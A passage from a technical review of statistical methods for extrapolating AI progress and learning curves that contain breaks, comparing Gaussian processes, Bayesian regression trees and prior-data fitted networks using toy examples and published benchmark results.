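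These tests forecast only one step ahead, where another break is unlikely. The toy series breaks about once in five steps. At that rate, a hazard of 0.2, the chance of three more steps without a break is 0.8³, or 51%. After a break, the new segment starts from the prior, so distant forecasts again depend heavily on the mean function the forecaster chose. *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection in the Covariance Structure* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adds statistical tests that confirm or reject each suspected break, so the method still finds breaks when the kernel's constants are poorly tuned.

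Another repair changes the noise and leaves the curve alone. Under normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 10 has a density about 10^22 times lower than an error of zero, so the curve has to bend towards an odd point. Student-t noise has heavier tails:

p(ε) ∝ (1 + ε²/(ν·c²))^(−(ν + 1)/2)

With a scale c of 1 and ν = 4, the density at an error of 10 is only about 3,400 times lower than at zero, so the curve doesn't have to bend toward an outlier. The formulas for the forecast and variance no longer hold exactly, so the forecaster has to approximate them. Osborne, Garnett and colleagues take a related approach in *Prediction and Fault Detection of Environmental Signals with Uncharacterised Faults*, using a "fault bucket" that absorbs faulty readings of an unknown type. Both approaches assume that the odd observations are errors and that the underlying curve is unchanged. That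 assumption suits a botched evaluation of one AI model but is wrong for a lasting level shift, because the model would have to treat half of the toy series as errors.

### Borrowing the shape from other learning curves

A single series with one jump provides little evidence for choosing a mean function or kernel. Developers who have trained many models can estimate both from earlier *learning curves*, which plot a model's performance during training.

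Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, predicted complete learning curves for models that the method had not seen. They used a *multi-output* Gaussian process, which treats many curves as related outputs of one model:

g ~ GP(0, k_g)

each curve ~ GP(g, k_l)

observation = curve + i.i.d. normal noise

All curves share the unknown mean function g, so observing one also informs the forecasts for the others. A hidden variable for each group of curves lets the model learn which groups resemble each other.

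Their main dataset contains 30 learning curves from small GPT-style language models, covering five embedding sizes and six layer counts, with 11 points per curve. When they held out the five largest models, their method predicted the loss with an average error of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for a hierarchical Gaussian process without the links between groups. Bayesian neural networks had errors of 2.7 or more, probably because there were so few curves to train on.

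Schram and colleagues then fitted a scaling law to the lowest losses at each level of compute, using real curves where they had them and predicted ones elsewhere. The table shows the fits for three ways of choosing the training curves. The slope is the exponent of compute, and the spread is over ten runs.

| Training curves | Share of full compute cost | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest selection | 21% | −0.043 ± 0.002 |
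| Intermediate selection | 34% | −0.052 ± 0.005 |
| All but the five largest models | 85% | −0.059 ± 0.006 |
| All 30 curves | 100% | −0.056 |

The selection that uses the least compute has the smallest spread and the largest error. Its slope differs from the slope fitted to all the curves by more than six times the stated spread. It predicts that a hundredfold increase in compute will reduce the loss by 18%, while the full data imply 23%. So the spread measures how much the procedure varies from run to run, not how far its answer may be from the truth. The more accurate selections save less compute, and leaving out only the five largest models saves just 15%. Choosing each new model to train by where the forecast was least certain gave the most reliable scaling laws. The curves all show validation loss, which falls fairly smoothly, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a larger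 model's curve jumps.

Lin and colleagues go further and drop the kernel formula. Their *empirical* Gaussian process takes the mean function and the kernel directly from R past curves y₁ to y_R:

μ(x) = (1/R)·Σᵢ yᵢ(x)

k(x, x′) = (1/(R − 1))·Σᵢ (yᵢ(x) − μ(x))·(yᵢ(x′) − μ(x′))

Lin and colleagues divide by R in the kernel, whereas Meta's engineers, discussed below, divide by R − 1. If past curves rose quickly and then flattened, the prior does too. Beyond the range of the past curves, Lin and colleagues' full method returns to an ordinary kernel, which keeps the interval from collapsing. On learning curves from 35 datasets, the method beat power laws and a network trained on simulated curves, especially when only a small part of the curve was visible. Accuracy improved steadily with more past curves (up to 1,000 per dataset). Lin and colleagues warn that the prior is hard to estimate from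 only a few.

In *Predictable Scaling*, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues at Meta (2026) forecast whether a proposed change to a recommendation model, which predicts what users will click on or buy, is worth a full training run. They train a smaller version of the model with and without the change, use an empirical Gaussian process to predict where each learning curve will end, and take the relative gap between the two endpoints as the forecast for the full-size model. The Gaussian process therefore extrapolates only over training steps, and the forecast separately assumes that the relative gap will be the same at full size.

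The prior came from 13 past runs for a feed-ranking model and 9 for a larger foundation model. The table gives the average error on changes held out from the fit, in units of the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

| Model and prediction target | Held-out changes | Small run's gap used directly | With the Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed model, clicks | 14 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
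| Foundation model, clicks (first output) | 7 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| Foundation model, clicks (second output) | 7 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Foundation model, conversions | 7 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The small runs used 79% to 88% less compute. The improvement on the feed model is small compared with standard errors of about 0.7, and Wesanekar and colleagues call it indicative. The gains on clicks for the foundation model are much larger but are based on seven changes. They also tested four public models, shrinking each in six ways, for 24 cases in total. The biggest improvement was from 4.57 to 0.89, but a simple linear correction reached 0.92. The paper claims an improvement in all 24 cases, but in one the Gaussian process changed nothing. The ranking of the proposed changes in that case was worse than random, and no extrapolation of the small run's curve could fix it.

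Wesanekar and colleagues reject a forecast when its standard deviation, divided by the size of the forecast and averaged over the remaining steps, exceeds a threshold. They call the uncertainty calibrated but don't report the threshold, how often the rule rejects a forecast, or how often the intervals contained the outcome.

The formulas show how this rule would handle a jump that no past run contained. With the empirical kernel, every forecast is the average past curve plus a weighted sum of past departures from it:

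forecast(x) = μ(x) + Σᵢ cᵢ·(yᵢ(x) − μ(x))

If none of the 13 curves jumps at x, no choice of weights produces a jump there. The variance at x reflects only how much the past runs differed, so it would be small wherever they agreed, and the rule would accept the forecast. If the new run had already jumped before the forecast, the standard deviation would not change, because it doesn't depend on the observed values. A separate filter could help in that case, because it rejects the forecast unless some past curve has a correlation of at least 0.9999 with the part of the new curve observed so far.

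Even if one past run had jumped, the empirical prior would give another jump too low a probability. Suppose that one of the 13 runs jumped by an amount J late in training and the others did not, with nothing earlier in the curves to tell them apart. The prior for the rise then has a mean of J/13 and a standard deviation of J/√13, or 0.28·J. A full jump is 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the normal distribution gives a rise at least that large a probability of about 1 in 2,000, although it happened in 1 of the 13 runs. Modeling runs that either jump or don't requires a distribution with two peaks, and a normal distribution has only one.

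## Bayesian regression trees and why their forecasts go flat

Standard Gaussian processes produce smooth curves and a single-peaked forecast, whereas regression trees produce curves made entirely of steps. A *regression tree* splits the range of x with yes-or-no questions, such as "is x above 2.5?", and predicts one constant value in each resulting interval, called a leaf.

In the toy series from the first section (10, 12, 14, 26, 28, 30 at x = 0 to 5), a tree with one split can divide the points in five places. The best constant for each leaf is the average of its points.

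| Split between | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf values | 10, 22 | 11, 24.5 | 12, 28 | 15.5, 29 | 18, 30 |
| Residual sum of squares | 280 | 157 | **16** | 157 | 280 |

A regression tree finds the step from the data, so the forecaster does not need to specify where it is. A Bayesian tree keeps every possible split and weights each by its probability. With a noise variance of 4 and a normal prior on the leaf values (mean 20, standard deviation 5), the split between 2 and 3 is about 25 million times as probable as either neighbouring split.

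The data can't show where between 2 and 3 the step falls. If every position is equally likely, the curve at x = 2.4 has a 60% chance of being at 12 and a 40% chance of being at 28. A Gaussian process with fixed constants can't produce this two-peaked distribution. Zhu and colleagues point out this difference between the two methods.

### A sum of small trees

One large tree can easily fit the noise, so *Bayesian additive regression trees* (BART), which Chipman, George and McCulloch introduced in 2010, add up many small ones:

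y = g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … + g_T(x) + i.i.d. normal noise

Each g is a regression tree, and T is often 200. The prior keeps the trees small by making each further split less likely. A leaf at depth d, where the undivided tree has depth 0, splits with probability

α·(1 + d)^(−β)

The usual choice is α = 0.95 and β = 2, which gives split probabilities of 95%, 24% and 11% at the first three depths. If there are always enough points to split, 5% of trees have no split, 55% have one and 28% have two.

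A second prior keeps each tree's contribution small. BART rescales the observations to run from −0.5 to 0.5 and gives every leaf value a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/(16T). The sum of T trees then has a standard deviation of 0.25 at any x, so the smallest and largest observations lie two standard deviations from the prior mean. In the toy series, the curve's prior at any x has mean 20 and standard deviation 5.

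No formula gives the updated distribution directly, so BART draws samples from it. Each round goes through the trees in turn:

1. Subtract the predictions of all the other trees from the data. The remainder R is what this tree has to explain.
2. Propose a random alteration to the tree. *Grow* splits a leaf, *prune* merges two leaves, *change* alters the rule at a split, and *swap* exchanges the rules of two splits.
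3. Accept or reject the altered tree.
4. Draw new leaf values.

After the last tree, the round ends with a new draw of the noise variance. The probability of accepting an altered tree S′ in place of the current tree S is

min(1, [p(R | S′)·p(S′)·q(S′→S)] / [p(R | S)·p(S)·q(S→S′)])

Here p(R | S) measures how well a tree explains the remainder, p(S) is the prior that favours small trees, and q is the probability of proposing a given change to the tree. An extra split therefore remains only if it improves the fit enough to offset the larger tree's lower prior probability.

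*Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (Wang, He and Hahn, 2022) reports that the experiments in the original BART paper typically discard 200 early rounds and then run 1,000 more. Each of the later rounds gives one staircase-shaped curve, and the forecast is the average of these curves. The average can look fairly smooth where the data rise steadily, because different trees put their steps in different places. Where the data contain a real jump, many trees split at the same place, so the jump remains in the average.

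### How BART compares with Gaussian processes on steps

Zhu and colleagues tested BART against Gaussian processes on a related problem, estimating the average of a function from a limited number of evaluations. Half the evaluations were at random points, and each method chose the rest where it was most uncertain. The Gaussian process used a Matérn kernel, a common alternative to the squared exponential, with its length scale fitted to the data. The table gives the average error over 20 runs for the two functions that contain a jump, along with the error from averaging random evaluations.

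| Function | Inputs | Evaluations | BART | Gaussian process | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step from 0 to 1 | 1 | 40 | 0.8% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Standard discontinuous test function | 1 | 40 | 6.1% | 16.1% | 15.5% |
| Single step from 0 to 1 | 10 | 400 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Standard discontinuous test function | 10 | 400 | 1.3% | 18.4% | 13.3% |

BART had the smallest error in every row. On the standard discontinuous function, the Gaussian process did slightly worse than the simple average. On smooth functions of one input, neither method was consistently better. Zhu and colleagues see BART as a complement to Gaussian processes, which can do better on smooth problems with few inputs.

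A large AI trend has about forty data points, the same as the number of evaluations here, so the one-input results suggest that BART can handle a jump in a short series. But the step function is flat on both sides of the jump, which suits a method that predicts constants, whereas AI trends usually keep rising before and after a jump. The comparison also tests only predictions inside the sampled range, where there are points on both sides of the jump.

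### What happens after the last observation

Standard BART software never places a split beyond the observed range, so in every tree x = 8 and all larger values fall into the same leaf as the last observation, x = 5. With a single split between 2 and 3, the toy forecast is 28 at x = 8 and at every larger x. If the tree also gave the last point its own leaf, the forecast would be 30. Both forecasts are well below 36, the value if the slope of 2 continues, and further below 46, the value if another step occurs.

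*GP-BART* (Maia, Murphy and Parnell, 2022) describes a result by Antonio Linero that explains why these forecasts differ from those in the previous section. Once the trees' splits are fixed, BART is a Gaussian process whose kernel is proportional to the share of trees in which two inputs fall into the same leaf. An input beyond the data falls into the same leaf as the last observed input in every tree, however far away it is. The forecast therefore stays at the last fitted value instead of returning to the mean function, as it does with a squared-exponential kernel, where correlation fades with distance.

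The interval also stays the same beyond the last observation, because BART computes it from the sampled curves and the estimated noise, and neither changes there. In the toy example, the single split leaves a residual sum of squares of 16, which implies a noise variance of about 4. The 95% interval is then roughly 23 to 33 at x = 6, x = 8 and x = 80. If the slope of 2 continues, the true value is 32 at x = 6, just inside the interval, and 34 at x = 7, outside it. The forecast doesn't have the two peaks that appear between x = 2 and x = 3, because no sampled tree contains a future step.

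Allowing splits beyond the data wouldn't be enough to fix this. Wang and colleagues argue that, far from the observations, BART should ideally revert to its prior. In the toy example, the prior for the curve has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, so its 95% range is about 10 to 30, which is wider than before but still excludes 36 and 46. A prior that keeps the curve within the range of past observations is a poor match for a trend that keeps exceeding that range.

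A forecaster could instead use the trees to model growth. The toy series rises by 2, 2, 12, 2 and 2, and a flat forecast of growth gives a straight-line forecast of the level. A tree with no split predicts the average rise of 4 per unit, which gives 42 at x = 8. A tree that puts the 12 in its own leaf can predict a rise of 2, which gives 36. Modeling growth removes the flat forecast, but isolating the jump requires a leaf with one observation, and taking differences doubles the variance of independent measurement noise.

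### How often the intervals miss

Wang and colleagues measured how badly the intervals fail outside the training data. They used XBART, a faster approximation to BART that grows new trees from scratch in each round. For each of four known functions, they generated 200 training points, each with ten inputs, and 200 test points from a wider distribution, about half of which fell outside the training range. They repeated this ten times. The table gives the share of test points that fell inside the 90% intervals.

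| True function | XBART, inside the range | XBART, outside | XBART plus Gaussian processes, outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of all ten inputs | 84% | 58% | 82% |
| Curve based on distance from a fixed point | 83% | 30% | 47% |
| Sine wave plus polynomial terms | 80% | 62% | 71% |
| Largest of three inputs | 85% | 77% | 87% |

For the distance-based curve, the typical error rose from 5.0 inside the range to 13.1 outside it, but the average interval width rose only from 13.6 to 14.0. The final column shows the results with Wang and colleagues' repair, which adds Gaussian processes to the leaves. The repair improved coverage for every function, but the intervals for the distance-based curve still missed more than half of the points outside the range.

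They also tried Jackknife+, which refits the model with each training point left out in turn and bases the interval on the resulting errors. Applied to XBART, it covered 31% to 80% of the outside points, hardly better than XBART alone, because errors inside the training range contain little information about errors outside it. On the weighted sum, XBART's coverage of outside points fell as the training set grew from 50 to 500.

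These figures may be too favourable for a trend over time. A test point with ten inputs can be outside the training range in only one of them, but when release date is the only input, a forecast is always outside that range.

### Putting Gaussian processes in the leaves

Several methods replace the constant in each leaf with a Gaussian process. *Bayesian Treed Gaussian Process Models with an Application to Computer Modeling* (Gramacy and Lee, 2007) developed the *treed Gaussian process* to predict the lift of a NASA rocket booster from its speed, angle of attack and sideslip angle. Lift changes sharply at the speed of sound, and a single kernel for the whole range would have smoothed out the change.

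Gramacy and Lee's method uses a single tree in which each leaf has its own straight-line trend plus a Gaussian process with its own length scale and noise. The curve can jump at a break, and rapid variation on one side doesn't shorten the length scale on the other. They show this with measurements of a motorcyclist's head acceleration just after an impact. The large swings in the middle of the recording made an ordinary Gaussian process too wiggly at both ends, while the treed version gave a flatter start and a smoother end.

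Averaging over many trees makes the fitted curve smooth where the data don't support a jump. It can also capture uncertainty about whether a past step was a break. In the toy example, a tree without a split roughly follows the single line, which reaches 45 at x = 8, while a tree with a split between 2 and 3 extends the line through the last three points, which reaches 36. The combined forecast can have a peak at each value, weighted by the probability of the corresponding tree. Gramacy and Lee's prior gives the first split a probability of 50%.

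Far from the data, the forecast follows the last leaf's line, and the interval keeps widening because the slope is uncertain. The lines in different leaves share a prior, which pulls the slope in a leaf with few points towards the slopes in the others. This helps after a level shift, where the slope hasn't changed, but after a slope change it pulls the forecast towards the old slope.

Gramacy and Lee fitted the booster model to 3,041 simulator runs. On runs left out of the fit, the 90% intervals contained 96% of the results, although this mostly tested interpolation. A short AI trend is a much harder case. Each leaf needs at least an intercept, a slope, a length scale and two variances, and a break in the middle of the 17 record-setting models on the ECI leaves eight or nine points on each side. When the data in a leaf look straight, the method can replace the Gaussian process with a straight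 line, which needs fewer parameters. It also requires a minimum number of points in each leaf, so it may be unable to split the data at a recent break with few points after it.

Maia and colleagues' GP-BART adds up 20 trees by default and puts a Gaussian process in every leaf. It can still jump at a split, and it needs fewer trees than BART because each leaf can fit a curve. But every leaf's Gaussian process has a constant mean, so the forecast still goes flat far beyond the data. As in ordinary BART, the prior also keeps the curve close to the observed range. In simulations with 100, 500 and 1,000 observations, GP-BART predicted more accurately than BART and the treed Gaussian process, especially in the smaller samples. These simulations had two inputs and used cross-validation, which leaves out random points, so they barely test forecasts beyond the data. Part of the advantage came from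 diagonal splits across two inputs, which are impossible when the only input is a date.

Wang and colleagues' method leaves the fitted BART model unchanged. In each tree, it adds a Gaussian process only when a new point falls outside the range of the data in its leaf. The tree's prediction is then the leaf's constant plus a correction based on the residuals in that leaf. The kernel's length scale is about three times the range of the leaf's data, so a local slope can continue some way past the data. Further out, the forecast returns to the leaf's constant, but with a wider interval than BART's.

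The toy example shows how much these choices matter. The table assumes a noise variance of 4 and one tree with a split between 2 and 3. GP-BART has its default variances and a length scale of 5, and the straight line has wide priors. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals.

| Contents of the last leaf | Forecast at x = 8 | Forecast at x = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, as in BART | 28 (23 to 33) | 28 (23 to 33) |
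| Gaussian process with a constant mean, as in GP-BART | 28 (21 to 34) | 24 (14 to 33) |
| Constant, plus Wang and colleagues' correction | 31 (23 to 39) | 28 (12 to 44) |
| Straight line, as in the simplest treed Gaussian process | 36 (24 to 48) | 180 (−31 to 391) |

If the slope of 2 continues, the true values are 36 at x = 8 and 180 at x = 80. Wang and colleagues' correction moves the forecast at x = 8 in the right direction and widens the interval enough to include 36, but at x = 80 it misses completely. The straight line gets both values right because it assumes continued growth. Its interval at x = 80 is too wide to be of much use, which fairly reflects how little three noisy points reveal about a slope. Its interval at x = 8 also includes 46, the value after another step, but only because the slope is so uncertain. None of the four methods assigns any probability to a future step itself.

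### A gate between the constant and the Gaussian process

*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) uses a gradual switch. An *oblique* tree splits on a weighted sum of several inputs, so one split could combine a model's training compute and its release date, for example. With a single input, an oblique split is the same as an ordinary one. The splits are uncertain, so the method sends each new point through the tree many times and averages the results, which spreads a break over a range of positions.

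Within each leaf, the forecast is

(1 − w)·(leaf average) + w·(Gaussian process forecast)

w = 1/(1 + e^(−(D − c)/s))

D is the distance of the new point from the centre of the leaf's data, measured in standard deviations when there is only one input. The constant c sets where the switch happens, and s sets how gradual it is. Near the data, w is close to zero and the leaf predicts its average with very little variance. Far away, w is close to one and the forecast comes mostly from the Gaussian process. With the usual stationary kernels, it then returns to the mean function with a wide interval.

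Small leaves make this gate unreliable, as Andonovikj and colleagues warn. The last leaf in the toy example contains x = 3, 4 and 5, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so x = 8 is four standard deviations away. They recommend a c between 4.5 and 6, but at those settings the leaf's average still has more than half the weight at x = 8, so the gate is mostly closed even that far beyond the data. Their automatic setting bases c on the distances of the training points, which would put it at about 1 here and open the gate. The forecast depends heavily on c, and three points aren't enough to determine it.

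Andonovikj and colleagues compared the method with the same oblique tree without Gaussian processes on 20 datasets, the smallest of which had 768 rows. The method had a lower error on 14, the same error on one and a higher error on five. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because they tried two kernels and kept whichever did better on the test data. They also tested extrapolation directly, using a true function that was a simple weighted sum of three inputs. The error was much lower with the Gaussian processes, and the reported uncertainty grew with distance from the training data. But the function had no break, so the test shows only that the method can continue a steady slope.

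### Suitability for AI trends

None of these papers forecasts AI progress, so we can only infer how well tree methods would do at it from their formulas and from tests on other kinds of data. A serious obstacle is that AI trends typically contain only 10 to 40 points. Wang and colleagues set the minimum leaf size to 20, which would prevent any split in the 17 ECI records and make the forecast their average. Andonovikj and colleagues require at least 10 points before splitting a leaf, so their tree could split the ECI series but not the toy one. A forecaster could lower these limits, but then a single unusual model could get its own leaf, and if it were the newest one, it alone would determine the forecast.

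Trees look more promising for describing past jumps than for extending a trend. They could be useful for a dataset of several hundred models with many inputs, such as compute, data, developer and release date, where a jump might affect only some developers. A forecast for a future date would still need a separate assumption about growth. When Wang and colleagues apply their method to medical-style treatment effects, they explicitly assume that the effect doesn't change abruptly outside the region with data. A forecaster who used the method for AI progress would likewise be assuming that no jump occurs beyond the data.

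## Networks trained on simulated curves, and a direct comparison of methods

To use a Gaussian process or BART, a forecaster has to express assumptions about the curve as a kernel or as rules for growing trees. A *prior-data fitted network* requires only a program that can generate plausible curves. The method has four steps:

1. Write a simulator that draws random curves, including their noise. This is the prior.
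2. Generate hundreds of thousands or millions of curves and hide the later part of each one.
3. Train a transformer to predict the hidden values from the visible ones.
4. Give the trained network the observed part of a real curve. It returns a forecast in one pass, without any further fitting.

Training maximizes the average, over all the simulated curves, of

log q(y* | x*, C)

Here C is the set of visible points, y* is the hidden value at x*, and q is the probability density that the network gives to that value. Suppose many simulated curves begin like the toy series (10, 12, 14, 26, 28, 30), and 60% of them equal 36 at x = 8 while 40% equal 46. The average is highest when the network gives 36 and 46 those same probabilities. A well-trained network therefore approximates the forecast that Bayes' rule would give, even if nobody can write the prior as a formula. The networks described here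 divide the range of y into 1,000 intervals and give each one a probability, so their forecasts can have two peaks.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* and found that it could approximate the forecasts of Gaussian processes far faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the kind of repeated random sampling that BART uses. Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply it to extrapolation, in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They trained their network, LC-PFN, on simulated curves that had no breaks. Each curve was a weighted sum of three smooth types of curve, with i.i.d. normal noise. With the same prior, LC-PFN was more than 10,000 times faster than MCMC and gave slightly better forecasts.

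### A simulator for curves with breaks

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, by Dongwoo Lee, Dong Bok Lee and colleagues, adds breaks. Its simulator produces three types of error curve:

- curves that fall without a break
- curves that fall throughout but have one, two or three breaks at random positions
- curves that fall, rise and fall again, in imitation of double descent

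Each falling segment follows M3 or M4, the two more flexible power-law forms described earlier, with randomly drawn constants. Rising segments follow an S-shaped curve. The simulator stretches each segment to a random height and shifts it to start where the previous one ended, so a level shift can appear only as a short, steep segment. It then adds independent noise whose standard deviation is typically about 0.02, on a scale where most errors lie between 0 and 1.

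Lee and colleagues trained their network on 1.6 million of these curves, each with 50 to 500 points, in about 2.6 hours on a single GPU. The forecaster doesn't have to choose the number of breaks, because the network learned from curves with different numbers.

### The head-to-head results

Lee and colleagues gave each method the early part of a real curve and scored its forecasts of the rest. The language group has 20 curves from earlier scaling studies and 24 that plot the loss of small GPT-style models against their size. ColPret is a collection of training curves from many language models.

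Each cell in the table gives the RMSLE (lower is better), followed by the log-likelihood for methods that produce a distribution. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the density that the method assigned to the actual results, so higher is better, and a confident but wrong prediction lowers it sharply. It depends on the scale of y, so it is comparable only within a column.

| Method | Images (72 curves) | Language (44) | ColPret (192) | Double descent (16) |
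|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor (M2), least squares | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.114 |
| M4, least squares | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| Broken power law, least squares | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| Power law with a floor (M2), MCMC | 0.078 / 2.29 | 0.037 / 1.64 | 0.053 / 1.84 | 0.120 / −10.84 |
| M4, MCMC | 0.042 / 3.02 | 0.024 / 2.22 | 0.042 / 1.79 | 0.093 / −0.26 |
| Broken power law, MCMC | 0.065 / 2.92 | 0.058 / 2.53 | 0.069 / 2.73 | 0.049 / 1.25 |
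| LC-PFN | 0.043 / 2.43 | 0.040 / 1.52 | 0.029 / **2.80** | 0.071 / 1.32 |
| Deep-kernel Gaussian process | 0.197 / −1.86 | 0.067 / 0.62 | 0.101 / 0.10 | 0.143 / −3.29 |
| New network | **0.028** / **3.33** | **0.019** / **2.77** | **0.027** / 2.79 | **0.034** / **2.57** |

The new network has the lowest RMSLE in every column. It also has the highest log-likelihood in every column except ColPret, where LC-PFN's is negligibly higher. On double descent, the density it assigned to the actual results was on geometric average about 3.7 times that assigned by the broken power law with MCMC. The power law with a floor can't produce a rising curve, and its log-likelihood was −10.84 because it put a narrow interval around the wrong shape.

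The network's lead over the broken power law is less secure than it looks in the table. Lee and colleagues had the fitting code but not the exact rules for choosing the number of breaks or discarding early points, so they tried four variants. On double descent, the RMSLE ranged from 0.038 to 0.099 across the variants, and the table shows one of the middle results, 0.047. The best variant is within half a percentage point of the network, and the comparison covers only 16 curves. On language, the best variant scored 0.0186 against the network's 0.0194, although some of its fits failed and don't count towards the average. The network's lead on images is larger, but about four-fifths of it comes from Caltech101, one of four sets of photographs.

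Simpler formulas also do better on several groups of curves within the wider averages.

| Curves | Best method | Its RMSLE | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation (5) | M4, MCMC | 0.0144 | 0.0248 |
| Language modeling (5) | M4, least squares | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| BIG-Bench (10) | M4, MCMC | 0.0083 | about 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100 images (18) | M4, least squares | 0.0315 | 0.0317 |

(The published BIG-Bench figure for the network, 0.0202, is identical to its figure for a set of bird photographs and doesn't fit the published average, which implies about 0.010.) Lee and colleagues suggest that the translation and language-modeling curves are so simple that training on complicated shapes makes the network worse at extrapolating them.

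The deep-kernel Gaussian process passes x through a small neural network before applying the kernel. It did badly everywhere, and some of its forecasts were negative, which is impossible for an error rate. But it learned from only the visible part of one curve, while the new network had learned from 1.6 million complete curves. A Gaussian process that Lin and colleagues built from past learning curves beat a network trained on simulated ones. So the 0.143 on double descent probably has more to do with the lack of a suitable prior than with Gaussian processes in general.

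The comparison doesn't include regression trees. In *When Data Is Scarce*, van Leeuwen and van Erp found that prior-data fitted networks predict better than tree-based methods on tables with fewer than 500 rows, but they didn't test extending a curve.

### How much depends on the simulated shapes

To measure what each part of the prior contributes, Lee and colleagues retrained the network with simpler simulators. The table gives the RMSLE.

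| Simulated curves | Images | Language | ColPret | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 and M4, no breaks | 0.038 | **0.015** | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| With breaks | 0.032 | **0.015** | **0.027** | 0.051 |
| With breaks and rising segments | **0.028** | 0.019 | **0.027** | **0.034** |

Adding breaks to the simulated curves improved forecasts for every group except language. On double descent, the network trained with breaks alone scored 0.051, slightly worse than the broken power law's 0.047. It moved ahead only once the simulator included curves that fall, rise and fall again. Those same curves made the language forecasts worse, which supports the idea that training on unneeded shapes hurts forecasts.

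Lee and colleagues also adjusted the simulator's settings by hand until its curves looked like real ones from various domains. This is a sensible way to build a prior, but it makes the test less independent. The good result on double descent shows that the network can extend a familiar shape, but it is little evidence of how the network would handle one nobody had thought to simulate.

The calibration results are mixed. Lee and colleagues compared each stated confidence level with how often the outcome fell within the corresponding interval, and averaged the squared differences.

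| Method | Images | Language | ColPret | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4, MCMC | **0.038** | 0.163 | 0.117 | 0.194 |
| Broken power law, MCMC | 0.077 | 0.124 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| LC-PFN | 0.181 | 0.267 | 0.107 | 0.150 |
| New network | 0.051 | **0.115** | **0.062** | **0.083** |

The new network is the best calibrated on three of the four groups, and M4 with MCMC is better on images. But if every confidence level counts equally, a score of 0.083 means a typical gap of about 29 percentage points between stated and actual coverage. That may overstate the problem if Lee and colleagues computed the score one curve at a time, because a forecast that misses one point on a curve tends to miss the others too. Even so, forecasters can't assume that the network's 90% interval contains 90% of outcomes.

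### Breaks after the cut-off

The forecasts also depend on the cut-off in each training curve, after which the rest is hidden from the network. For curves that fall throughout, Lee and colleagues placed the cut-off only after the final break. They argue that a falling curve contains too little information to predict its next break, so training with earlier cut-offs would produce very wide intervals and poor forecasts. For curves that fall, rise and fall again, they placed the cut-off only during the rise or the final fall.

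A simple simulator for the toy series shows how much this matters. Suppose y rises by 2 per unit of x, with a 20% chance in each unit of an extra step of 10. The observed series ends at 30 when x = 5. The table shows what a well-trained network would predict for x = 8 under two rules.

| Cut-off during training | 36 | 46 | 56 | 66 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after the last step | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36 |
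| Anywhere | 51% | 38% | 10% | 1% | 42 |

Both rows use the same simulated curves. With the first rule, the network never has to predict a step, so it learns that the curve always continues smoothly. Lee and colleagues' rule has the same effect on falling curves. The network can detect a past break and extend the segment that follows it, but its interval doesn't allow for another break.

In Lee and colleagues' plots of double-descent curves, the network forecasts that the error will eventually fall when the visible part of the curve ends during the rise, while the broken power law with MCMC extends the rise indefinitely. When the visible part ends during the first fall, the network forecasts a continued fall and misses the rise, which they consider impossible to predict from the data.

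The simulator does allow one kind of jump after the cut-off. An M4 segment can stay almost flat before it drops, and the visible part of the curve can end during that flat stretch. The network could therefore learn that a flat curve may drop later. But Lee and colleagues give no separate results for such curves, and a flat curve that is about to drop may look just like one that has reached its floor.

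The assumption that a rising error will fall again is also questionable. Lee and colleagues say that this happens in most cases, but their simulator makes it happen every time. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, collected curves of error against the amount of training data for 28 learning methods on 265 datasets. About 14% of the curves departed significantly from the usual pattern of steady improvement with diminishing returns. On some of them, the error fell at first, then rose and never came back down. A network trained on Lee and colleagues' simulator would probably wrongly forecast a recovery on such a curve. Most of the methods in the collection are older and simpler than modern language models, so the 14% doesn't carry over directly to those models. The rate was 28% for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network.

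### Learning from real curves instead

Researchers can avoid designing a simulator by training a network on real curves. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network called NeuNeu on 9,504 accuracy curves from testing 144 small language models on 66 tasks during their training. NeuNeu uses a language model's accuracies so far and the probabilities it assigns to individual tokens to predict how its accuracy will change over the rest of the training run.

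Hu and colleagues tested the methods on new runs, including some from model families absent from the training data. Given the accuracies from the first 20% of each run, NeuNeu and LC-PFN predicted the rest. Across ten groups of tasks, the average error was 1.8 percentage points for NeuNeu and 3.1 for LC-PFN. Always predicting the average accuracy for the task gave an error of 5.5. A version of NeuNeu that used only past accuracies had an error of 2.1, so most of the improvement over LC-PFN did not depend on the token probabilities.

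A broken power law had an error of 3.5, but this doesn't measure how well the law extends a partly observed curve. Hu and colleagues fitted it to earlier runs to convert loss into accuracy, then predicted each new run's accuracy from its true future loss, without using any of that run's accuracies.

NeuNeu's 80% interval contained 77.6% of the outcomes. This is encouraging for runs that resemble past ones, but training on real curves doesn't help with a jump that none of those curves contained. Hu and colleagues did not test Lee and colleagues' network, so that network's lead in the head-to-head table still depends on its developers' own comparison.

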